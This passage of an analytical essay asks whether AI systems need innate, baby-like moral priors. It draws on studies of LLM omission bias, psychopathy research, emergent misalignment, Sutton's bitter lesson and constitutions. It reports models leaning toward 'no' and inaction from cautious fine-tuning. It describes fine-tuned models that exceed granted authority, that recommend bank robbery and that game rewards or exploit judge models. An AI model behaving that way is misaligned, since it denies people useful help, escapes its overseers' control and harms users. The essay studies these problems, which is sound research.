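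Feedback can also produce a bias that only looks inherited. People show omission bias, treating harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, they recommended inaction more often than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip if someone asked "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes the same pattern in more everyday dilemmas.

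Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases, including the exaggerated omission bias, probably came from the fine-tuning that makes a model into a chatbot rather than from human writing. That makes sense, because a company worried about harmful advice will tend to reward caution, and "no" and "do nothing" both sound cautious. Human-like biases in a chatbot are therefore weak evidence that it inherited anything from text unless the model had them before fine-tuning.

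### Evolved biases and cultural ones

Even when a bias does come from the text, it may be cultural rather than evolved. This doesn't matter much for premise (4) alone, because a model that learned to favour helpers from sermons has still learned to favour helpers. But it does affect how far designers can count on the bias being present. Nearly any large collection of human writing should carry the effects of an evolved bias, but a cultural bias will be there only if the collection includes enough writers from cultures that have it.

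One clue is whether a value turns up everywhere. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how people live) from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behavior, such as helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and respecting others' property. In 961 of the 962 cases where they could tell how people judged the behavior, people thought it good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, using a program that counts morally relevant words, and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

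This is good evidence that approval of helping is close to universal, but something can be universal without being innate. All known societies cook, for example, but people have to learn how. Groups that didn't praise cooperation may have fallen apart, leaving the ones that did. The word counts are also limited because they measure the vocabulary of ethnographers, who were often outsiders writing in English.

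Models don't reflect all of these societies equally. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70.

The two findings are easy to reconcile if people everywhere approve of helping but disagree about whom to help and how much to give up for them. A model would then learn the approval from almost any society's text, but learn the details mostly from the societies that write the most. The results from Trhlik and colleagues are consistent with this, since the details shifted while the broad ordering held. But the details don't simply follow the developer's country. On questions such as which country has better vibes, models from France, China and the United States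 all favoured countries in the Global South on average.

Impatience about money might be a better test than helping, because other animals show something similar. If someone discounts the future exponentially, money loses the same proportion of its value to her with every month of delay. If $1,000 in ten months is worth half as much to her as $1,000 now, then $1,000 in 60 months is worth 1/2⁶, or about 1.6%, as much. If she discounts hyperbolically instead, money delayed by n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) as much as money now. When its value halves after ten months, k is 0.1, and after 60 months the money is still worth 1/7, or about 14%, as much.

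People's choices between earlier and later rewards tend to fit a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one. So do pigeons' choices, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on language. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, and GPT-4o's choices closely followed the hyperbolic curve. GPT-4o seems to have acquired an evolved bias through text, though it could have learned the curve from economists' and psychologists' descriptions of hyperbolic discounting. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose choices were too inconsistent to fit any curve.

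A more promising test would be to vary the training text. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing the training data, whereas cognitive biases are everywhere in language and much harder to remove. A bias that survived in models trained on writing from very different societies would be a better candidate for an evolved one. Evidence from infants could then complete the case, but for a preference for helpers, that evidence rests largely on where 36 newborns looked. The amount of text is also a problem, because the surviving literature of classical Latin comes to roughly ten million words, and the small models in the experiment by Tice and colleagues were trained on tens of thousands of times as much.

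### What doesn't get written down

People write about what is unusual. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found that a huge collection of web text mentioned murder more often than breathing. Everyday help, like breathing, often goes unmentioned. A man who holds a door open for a woman with a pram will probably never mention it, and nor will she. This may be one reason why BERT gave such low scores to helping old people and to eating, which it scored at 0.1 while people scored it at 0.8 or 0.9.

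Many feelings are never written down either, or are written down only after the writer has thought about them. A mother may write in a forum, once her baby is asleep, that the crying is wearing her down. The fast, bodily reaction that got her out of bed before she was fully awake leaves much less trace in text. If human values depend on reactions like this, as the weaker version of premise (2) suggests, text may describe caring about others well but convey much less of what drives it.

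Raters could in principle fill the gap, but they react to paragraphs on a screen rather than to a crying baby. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used only about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Forty people are probably enough to convey that cruelty is bad, but they can't represent humanity on questions they disagree about themselves.

People distinguish helping from hindering in what they write and mostly favor the helper, and models learn this from the text. Premise (4) is therefore probably false as a claim about the general preference for helpers. It is more plausible for the quick reactions that people have but don't write about.

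### Training on text without judgments

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in their models' training data, but not the rest of the human writing. To test premise (4) directly, researchers would have to remove the judgments from writing about people. They would keep the sentence "Ana carried the old man's shopping up the stairs" and delete "which was kind of her", along with praise, blame, thanks, apologies and morals at the end of stories. They would train a comparison model on the same amount of text with the judgments left in. They would then give both models neutral descriptions of unfamiliar scenes, such as blocks pushing one another up and down a hill, and ask each model to choose which block to deal with.

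If the judgments in human text supply the bias, only the comparison model should favour the Helper. If premise (4) is right, neither model should. Both might, however, because the edited text would still record what people do. It might show, for example, that Ana was invited to tea and the neighbour who blocked the stairs was not. A model could learn from many such cases that helpers make good company, much as the baby does in Benton and Lapan's account.

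Editing the text is the hard part. Removing every document that contains a judgment would leave little besides timetables and manuals. Removing only the sentences that state a judgment would miss words like "betrayed", which both describe an act and condemn it. A language model could rewrite the text in neutral terms, but its own values would affect which terms it treated as neutral. The computing cost is less of an obstacle, since each of the four models in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, which a well-funded university group could afford.

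The researchers could then train both models on the same human feedback and count how many comparisons each needed before it reliably favoured helpers in new scenes. If the model whose training text contained no judgments caught up after a few hundred comparisons, the judgments in the other model's text had supplied little that raters couldn't quickly replace. If it was still behind after 100,000, most of the prior had come from the text.

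## Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model in that experiment might describe the Helper as the kinder block and still choose to deal with the Hinderer. Similarly, a value learner could learn accurately what people approve of without becoming disposed to act on it. A good con man, for example, knows that people feel obliged to return favours, so he does his victim a small favour before he asks for her savings. An AI system like him could pass any ethics exam, but its marks would be little evidence of what it would do with access to her bank account.

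A defender of premise (4), that text and feedback do not supply the bias toward helpers, can use this distinction. Much of the evidence against the premise, such as BERT's scores, is about what models represent, and even the choices that Tice and colleagues recorded were answers to written questions. The defender can accept this evidence and reply that it doesn't show a model being drawn to the helper.

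### Being drawn to the helper

A baby could tell helping from hindering without caring how either scene ended, but one that consistently reaches for the Helper block must also prefer it. So infant research, where it finds a preference at all, is mainly evidence about motivation.

Infants' attraction to helpers is a narrower motivation than the one AI developers want. A baby may like helpers without wanting to help anyone, just as an adult can like helpful neighbours only because their help is useful. Hamlin's moral core also includes concern for others, but the hill paradigm doesn't measure that.

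### People who know and don't care

Psychopathic traits include callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt and empathy. If people with these traits answer moral questions the same way other people do, someone can know what is right without caring about it.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men from the general population. Some dilemmas involved harming a person up close, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, while others involved a less direct act, such as flipping a switch. All three groups accepted the less direct harms more often, and their judgments did not differ significantly. A stress test raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic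 offenders.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. An experiment with 14 psychopathic offenders could easily miss a moderate difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where up-close harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic offenders accepted the harm more often than the other men did. The men also answered "Would you X?", a question about what they would do. If psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, they should differ most from other people on this kind of question.

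Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students about knowledge and action separately. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are approaching 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes to a room where one patient is sleeping. The students answered whether diverting the fumes was acceptable and whether they would do it. They also filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. Scoring ten points higher on its emotional coldness scale multiplied the odds of answering "I would do it" by about 1.5 and the odds of answering "it is acceptable" by about 1.1, and the second effect was not distinguishable from no effect.

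This pattern is what we would expect if people can know without caring, but the evidence is modest. The students were healthy, 91 of them were women, and the effect of the total psychopathy score on choice was barely significant (p = 0.048). Tassy and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because some asked for judgments and others for choices. They say the Dutch study asked for judgments. But Cima and colleagues, who ran that study, report their question as "Would you X?", which asks for a choice. If Tassy and colleagues' explanation were right, the psychopathic offenders in that study should have answered differently from the other men.

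Sacrificial dilemmas are also an odd test of whether someone knows right from wrong, because many thoughtful people would sacrifice one person to save several. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies of 4,376 participants. The studies used either these dilemmas or tests of the reasons people give for moral decisions. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests. The larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

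Some evidence does point to gaps in knowledge. Young children think hitting is wrong even if someone in authority allows it, but they don't think this about talking out of turn. *Psychopaths and blame* describes research by James Blair in which psychopaths tended to miss this distinction and treated both as wrong regardless of permission. Blair's sample was small, and later research that made it harder for people to fake good answers found no overall link between psychopathy and the ability to draw the distinction. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a more specific gap, with psychopathic traits affecting people's judgments about frightening others but barely affecting those about physically hurting them.

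On balance, people with strong psychopathic traits seem to know most of what others know about right and wrong, and to differ more in how much they care. This somewhat supports the view that caring requires more than information. It supports an inborn bias toward helpers much more weakly, because nobody knows whether these adults had the bias as babies. Tan and colleagues' follow-up of Hamlin's babies found at most a weak link between the bias and later callousness.

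### The actor and the language model

An actor who plays Iago has to know how a villain talks, but he also has motives of his own, which he acts on once the play is over. He may deceive Othello on stage every night and then drive his co-star home. The audience can't tell from the performance whether he is honest.

A freshly pretrained language model can continue a story as either a saint or a crook. Pretraining rewards it for predicting both accurately, because human text contains both. But it is hard to say what, if anything, in the model would correspond to the actor's life after the play. It may be more useful to ask which characters the model tends to produce when the text so far leaves the matter open. As a simplification,

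P(next words) = Σ P(character) × P(next words | character),

where the sum runs over all the characters who might be speaking. The second factor is knowledge of how each character behaves. The first is the nearest thing the model has to a disposition, and it depends on both the training and the prompt. A model could therefore know saints and crooks equally well and still nearly always produce the saint.

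### Hume's argument

The idea that information can't supply motivation goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and called it the "slave of the passions", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains. A man can work out where a well is, but he won't walk there unless he wants water. Hume also thought that moral distinctions come from the approval or disapproval that spectators feel when they consider someone's character or actions. A baby watching one block push another uphill is in almost the same position as those spectators.

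Applied to value learners, the argument is that data about human values give a learner beliefs about what people approve of, but it acts on those beliefs only if it also wants something. More data of the same kind would only add beliefs, so the wanting has to come from another source. In humans, the argument goes, that source is innate evaluation, so an AI system needs a counterpart.

Some philosophers reject the second step because they think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated not to do it. On their view, the psychopath hasn't judged the act wrong and knows only what other people call wrong. This is partly testable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is related both to people's own standards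 and to their understanding of society's, which doesn't fully fit either view.

The last step is even weaker. Hume claims that action requires a passion, but a passion can be acquired. Someone who hated opera at 20 may queue for tickets at 50. Acquired tastes may well grow out of inborn ones, such as a liking for company or melody, but that supports only the weaker version of premise (2), that human values depend on some unlearned social bias.

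### Training as the source of motivation

People who rely on training reply that it gives a model more than beliefs. When developers fine-tune a model on helpful responses, they directly raise the probability that it will respond helpfully, rather than first teaching it what helpfulness is and then giving it a reason to act on that knowledge. If a disposition is just a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, training produces dispositions, and designers don't need to add a drive to create them.

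Hume could accept this reply, because the evaluation still comes from the raters who preferred one response to another, or from the developers who chose the examples, rather than from the facts. The reply therefore counts against the claim that an AI system needs an innate drive, but it still requires someone to do the evaluating.

A child who is distressed by another child's crying still feels that distress when she moves to a new school, where it can keep correcting what she has learned. Developers usually apply a model's reward only during training, so afterwards the model has only the habits that the reward produced. How well it behaves in new situations therefore depends heavily on how firmly training establishes those habits. Proposals to build social drives into an AI's reward are partly an attempt to improve them.

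### Insecure code and bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 coding requests paired with responses that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user wanted insecure code for educational purposes.

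In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it extends well beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The rates vary a lot between models and training sets. In another group's experiment, cited by Wang and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code 75% of the examples had to be bad.

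To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most powerful one was usually most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) similarly strengthened single features in four other models, which raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

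Wang and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that the bad examples make the bad characters more likely. Suppose a model gives a 2% weight to a crook who writes insecure code half the time, and 98% to a helper who does so once in 100 requests. After one piece of insecure code, Bayes' rule raises the crook's weight to

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51,

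and after a second piece to 0.98. But if a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, the helper would write it too, so the weights barely move. This fits the result for code with an educational purpose.

The calculation fails to predict how easily the change can be reversed. After 6,000 bad examples, the odds would favour the crook so heavily that a few good ones wouldn't matter. Yet when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Training evidently doesn't add up evidence as Bayes' rule does, and recent examples can override many more earlier ones.

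Later research complicates this account. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the quick recovery in its experiments was largely due to a difference in training response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. They doubt that fine-tuning produces a stable change inside the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model shifts to a worse character or loses some of its ability to keep characters apart. If it loses that ability, the fine-tuning damages knowledge as well as conduct, and emergent misalignment is not simply a case of a model that knows what people value but has stopped acting on it. The paper proposes testing this by repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to answer questionnaires in different characters the way it did before.

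Whichever explanation is right, these experiments count against the idea that training firmly sets a model's conduct. But they don't show that models lack an inborn drive that would do so. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Before it was trained on the bad examples, it gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. Something in its pretraining or helpfulness training had already made it behave mostly decently.

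An AI model can also act badly without anything like malice. In 2026, developers found models exceeding the authority they had been given, and OpenAI dropped a planned release partly because the model would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up too easily. That sounds more like a conflict between two trained dispositions than a lack of any disposition.

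### Children who know they should share

Humans also act against values they know, whatever innate priors they have. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. Some children could share them with another child who would come later. Others said how many they should share, or predicted how many they would. The table gives the average number of stickers.

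| Age | Should share | Would share | Did share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

The youngest children knew they should share about half of their stickers, but they didn't. Those who were only asked to predict what they would do expected to keep most of their stickers, so a last-minute failure of willpower doesn't explain why the youngest shared less than they thought they should. Differences in self-control also didn't explain why older children shared more. Smith and colleagues think children give the norm more weight as they grow up. Different children answered each question, and only 11 of the youngest had real stickers to give away, so the numbers are rough.

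When a model acts against values that it can describe well, this is weak evidence that it lacks an innate prior. These three-year-olds behaved the same way, and they presumably lacked nothing that three-year-olds normally have. The children's improvement doesn't settle much either, because the weight they gave to sharing could have grown through maturation, upbringing or both.

The breadth of emergent misalignment is better evidence that models lack an innate prior than misconduct alone is. A plumber whose boss teaches him to cut corners may become a bad plumber, but he probably won't start recommending bank robbery to his friends. Perhaps his values depend on feelings that his job doesn't affect. But he also has decades of other experience, and his boss can't directly adjust the connections in his brain the way fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights.

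Early training might provide some of the same stability without any innate drive. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the good examples still had an effect after later training. But the later training was also meant to make the models behave well, so the experiment didn't test whether the good examples would have protected a model against training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code.

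## Whether scale makes hand-built moral priors unnecessary

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, researchers decided how a well-behaved AI system acts and added documents that showed it. Someone who trusts in scale could see this as a stopgap and expect a large enough model with enough data to learn how to behave without hand-picked examples, let alone a built-in counterpart of a baby's preference for helpers. People who think so usually cite Richard Sutton's bitter lesson, although Sutton was writing about problems such as chess and speech recognition.

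### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the rest.

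Most computer chess researchers had tried to build in a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, helped by programs that learned which positions were promising by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from images have replaced programs written to look for edges or cylinders.

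According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He would therefore build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, a list close to what nativist psychologists think babies start with.

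Sutton chose his four fields himself, so they aren't a random sample, and his account of vision contains an exception. He notes that modern networks keep convolution, a symmetry that people built in to make a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks AI needs more innate machinery, similarly pointed out that the program that learned Go without any human games still had a search procedure that people had designed. But later results have mostly favoured Sutton. Since 2020, networks without convolution have matched convolutional ones at recognising images when trained on enough images.

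### Winning and wanting to win

In all of Sutton's cases, scale produced better ways to reach a goal that people had supplied. Chess researchers programmed in checkmate as the goal, and speech researchers decided that a system's output should match what the speaker said.

His lesson is therefore about priors that help a system predict the world or plan, such as the expectation that a dropped cup will fall. Other priors set a system's goals, as a dislike of pain does. Dropping a cup will soon correct a child who expects it to float, but no experiment would show her that she was wrong to dislike pain.

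Older chess programs contained hand-written evaluations, such as counting a queen as worth nine pawns, and programs that learned by self-play did better without them. The bitter lesson thus applies to evaluations that serve a further goal, such as winning. If helpers are worth favouring only because they make good partners, a system trained to find good partners can learn to favour them. But it can't learn this way that a partner's welfare matters even when the partner is no use to it.

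More computation can also make a badly chosen aim worse. Take an AI tutor whose reward is its pupil's exam score. Most of the strategies it could try are honest, but one in 1,000 steals the answers, and that one scores highest. If the tutor tries n strategies at random and keeps the best, the chance that it ends up cheating is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 1% for 10 strategies, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

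There is still a good argument for extending the lesson to values. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and human values certainly seem to be. Anyone who tried to write them all down would leave most of them out, so a machine will have to learn the details from people. But a machine can learn what people value without caring about it, as a con man does when he studies his victims.

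### Babies' intuitions about moving shapes

A preference for helpers requires some grasp of what others are trying to do, and the bitter lesson applies directly to that grasp. In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues took the nativist side, arguing that machines would need something like infants' "start-up software", including basic intuitions about objects and other minds. One of their examples was a neural network that played the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as people who had practised for two hours. Scale and better general methods have since weakened this example. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it did badly at some of them.

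Lake also helped design the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), which adapts infant experiments to test machines' intuitions about other minds. In one of the original experiments, babies of five and nine months repeatedly watched a hand reach for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked longer if the hand went left again, now for the bear, apparently because they expected it to reach for the ball.

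In the machine version, a simple shape moves around a grid seen from above. The model gets eight scenes of the shape's behavior, then a ninth with either an expected or an unexpected ending. It succeeds if its worst prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing gives 50%. Some scenes test whether the model predicts that a shape will go for the object it preferred before, and whether it attributes that preference only to that shape. Others involve goals that are out of reach, keys that are useful only when something is locked, and shapes that do or don't take the shortest path, but no scenes involve helping or hindering.

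Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 practice episodes, trained three kinds of neural network on 80% of them and kept the rest to check the training. The networks learned the practice tasks well but did much worse on the test. A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reported nearly perfect scores from a model with far more built in.

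| What the model must judge | Three neural networks, 2021 | Structured Bayesian model, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient movement | 83–89% | 96.0% |
| Preference for an object | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Different preferences of different agents | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| Goals out of reach | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| Actions as means to an end | 67–80% | 98.5% |

On the preference task, two of the networks tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object. The third did worse than chance because it had learned where the shape usually went, and the preferred object was somewhere else in the test.

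The Bayesian model starts from the assumptions that every agent has preferences among objects and is more or less efficient at getting what it wants. It takes the probability of each action a in situation s to be

P(a) = e^(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(β × Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is higher the less effort the agent would need to reach its goal after taking that action. If β is 0, the agent moves at random, and as β grows its path gets more direct. The model infers β and the preferences from what the agent does. Preferences work much like a tally. Say the model starts with a count of one for a blue object and one for a red one. After the agent has gone to the blue object eight times out of eight, the probability that it will do so again is

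(1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 0.9,

so a trip to the red object is surprising. If a different agent appears, its tally starts at one each, and neither choice is surprising.

The result is impressive, but the comparison was lopsided. The Bayesian model received the positions of everything directly, whereas one of the networks had to predict video frames. The Bayesian model's designers also gave it the rules for keys and barriers, and they knew which five abilities the benchmark would test. Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues credit the built-in structure for the result, but concede that such models take more engineering, which gets harder in realistic settings. Sutton could fairly say that hand-built knowledge always looks good at this stage.

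### What newer models do

The 2021 scores are outdated because those networks were small and trained only on the practice episodes. More recent tests with larger models still show some advantage from built-in structure.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested whether the concept of animacy helps networks learn to predict where an actor in a simple scene will go next. People and animals went to the same object as before, even when it had moved, while things like suitcases went back to the same place. With 320 training examples, a network that also received a label for whether the actor was animate became perfectly accurate, while a network without the label reached about 80%. Four times as much data raised the unlabelled network only to 87%. In a related test with actors that hadn't appeared in training,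 the network with the label scored 100% and the one without it scored 65%.

The label made the task much easier because it determines which of two rules applies in these scenes. So the experiment shows that a learner with the right concept needs less data, but it doesn't show that the concept has to be innate. Treger and Ullman propose training the visual part of large models on concepts that infants acquire early. Their proposal concerns what a system learns first, so Sutton's argument is weaker against it than against writing the concepts in by hand.

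*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested whether 16 models that take in both images and text can use gestures and other nonverbal signals to cooperate or compete. Most of the open-source models couldn't produce signals that pointed anywhere consistently. When signals were usable, the models receiving them failed to act on them. A system with a dedicated structure for reasoning about others' beliefs did both, which the paper presents as evidence that the models' architecture is at fault. That conclusion seems premature, because the system's success shows that the task is possible, not that a larger model without such a structure would fail. Two of the models the paper singles out have only about 8 billion parameters, judging by their names.

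Some of the trouble was probably visual. One of those two models behaved nearly the same whatever images it received, and the other produced better signals without any images. *BabyVision* (2026), which compares models with children aged 3 to 12 on visual skills that develop before language, cites earlier research in which a model scored 42.9% on a demanding test of reasoning about images without receiving the images. A model that fails a test based on a puppet show may therefore understand helping well but not see what the puppets are doing.

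Larger models will probably close most of these gaps, as they have in other areas. If they do, there will be less reason to build in a conceptual framework for agents and goals, but the case for building in a motive won't change.

### Rules, judges and written principles

Developers can put moral knowledge into a system by writing rules for it to check before it acts. In 2009, for example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would stop a military robot from making attacks that broke constraints based on the laws of war. Such a rule is clearly an engineered prior, because no amount of data will change it. It is also very hard to write well, because it runs into the sort of endless complexity that Sutton warns about. A rule against pushing people downhill, for instance, would forbid a mother from giving her son's sledge a shove. A programmer could add an exception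 for sledges, but then the rule would allow pushing a sledge towards a road.

In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that learned from 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Delphi rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Hand-written rules would need many exceptions to make such distinctions. But users soon found that Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. In a 2025 journal paper, the researchers describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States. They report that it generalised better than off-the-shelf language models but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also tried combining its learned judgments with explicit moral principles, an approach they trace to the philosopher John Rawls, and found this promising.

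General-purpose models have since become good at producing moral judgments. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. People can rate advice highly even when it is wrong. Still, this result looks a lot like the bitter lesson, and it suggests that purpose-built judges like Delphi may not be needed for long.

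Making another system act on a judge's verdicts is a different problem. If developers use Delphi's scores as the reward for training an AI system, training will favour whatever Delphi wrongly approves of. Mischievous users found the phrase about genocide, and a system rewarded for high scores could find such phrases by trial and error.

The third method, which large AI companies now favour, is to write principles in ordinary language. Anthropic introduced its version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafted a response to a harmful request, critiqued the draft using a principle from a short list, and revised it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the revisions. Next, a model used the principles to pick the better of two responses, and these choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. Anthropic's current constitution is much longer and puts more weight on explaining its reasons and on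 good judgment. It also includes a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on whose instructions take priority. It has some rules that nobody can override and many defaults that users or developers can change.

These documents reach the model as data, like everything else it learns from, but the developers chose them to make the model favour some conduct over other conduct. That bias is in place before a customer asks a question. A prior can be learned, as the doctor's was, so it seems fair to call a constitution an engineered prior that the model learns from data.

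Even so, a constitution works very differently from anything a newborn could have. The instruction to be kind would do nothing for a network with random weights, because the network would have no concept of kindness until pretraining supplied one. A constitution is therefore more like a letter of advice to an adult than like an instinct. Because it relies on learned concepts, it also withstands the bitter lesson better than Arkin's rules would. The instruction can stay the same while a more capable model gets better at working out what kindness requires.

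It may no longer apply if developers change how they build AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes expects future systems to rely much more on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and points out that developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. A developer could get around this by having a language model score the system's behavior against the principles, but the system may then learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as it could with Delphi's.

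### The sweet lesson

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone accepts that simple general methods have done very well but draws a different conclusion from Sutton's. In an essay for Asterisk, he divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored training signals, which determine what a system gets rewarded or corrected for. His "sweet lesson", which builds on Byrnes's account of the brain, is that brains contain teachers as well as learners, and researchers should try to find those teachers and learn from them.

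Marblestone argues that survival and reproduction are useless as rewards for a young animal, because by the time it learned from them it would be dead or would have failed to mate. Evolution therefore supplied intermediate rewards, such as pleasure in food, warmth, play and company. He thinks differences in these rewards between species explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains are built in much the same way.

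Songbirds show how little content a reward needs. A young bird listens to an older tutor, memorises the song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes out closer to or further from the remembered song. The bird inherits a drive to copy its tutor but has to learn the song. A similar prior would give a machine a reason to care about people and leave it to learn from them what helping involves.

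Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain as evidence that evolution mainly shaped the brain's rewards. The study found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where he and Byrnes think most of the teaching signals are produced. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the area where flies form associations. Both findings fit his view, but those mouse brain regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature, so the number of cell types there shows little about how many serve social behavior.

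A follower of Sutton might answer that hand-designed rewards are just more human knowledge, and that computation should find the rewards too. Researchers can have a computer search through thousands of reward functions and keep the best, but they have to define "best", which is again a choice about aims. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, a standard most developers wouldn't want for AI.

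This seems to me a sound limit on the bitter lesson, but it doesn't show that current AI needs anything from neuroscience. Marblestone himself says that if making language models larger is enough to reach general intelligence, we can learn little about AI safety from this account of the brain. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how brains steer themselves might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

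### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) discuss where rewards should come from and predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly from their own experience. They argue that human data is running out and can't take these systems far beyond what people already know. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents the essay as a successor to Sutton's bitter lesson.

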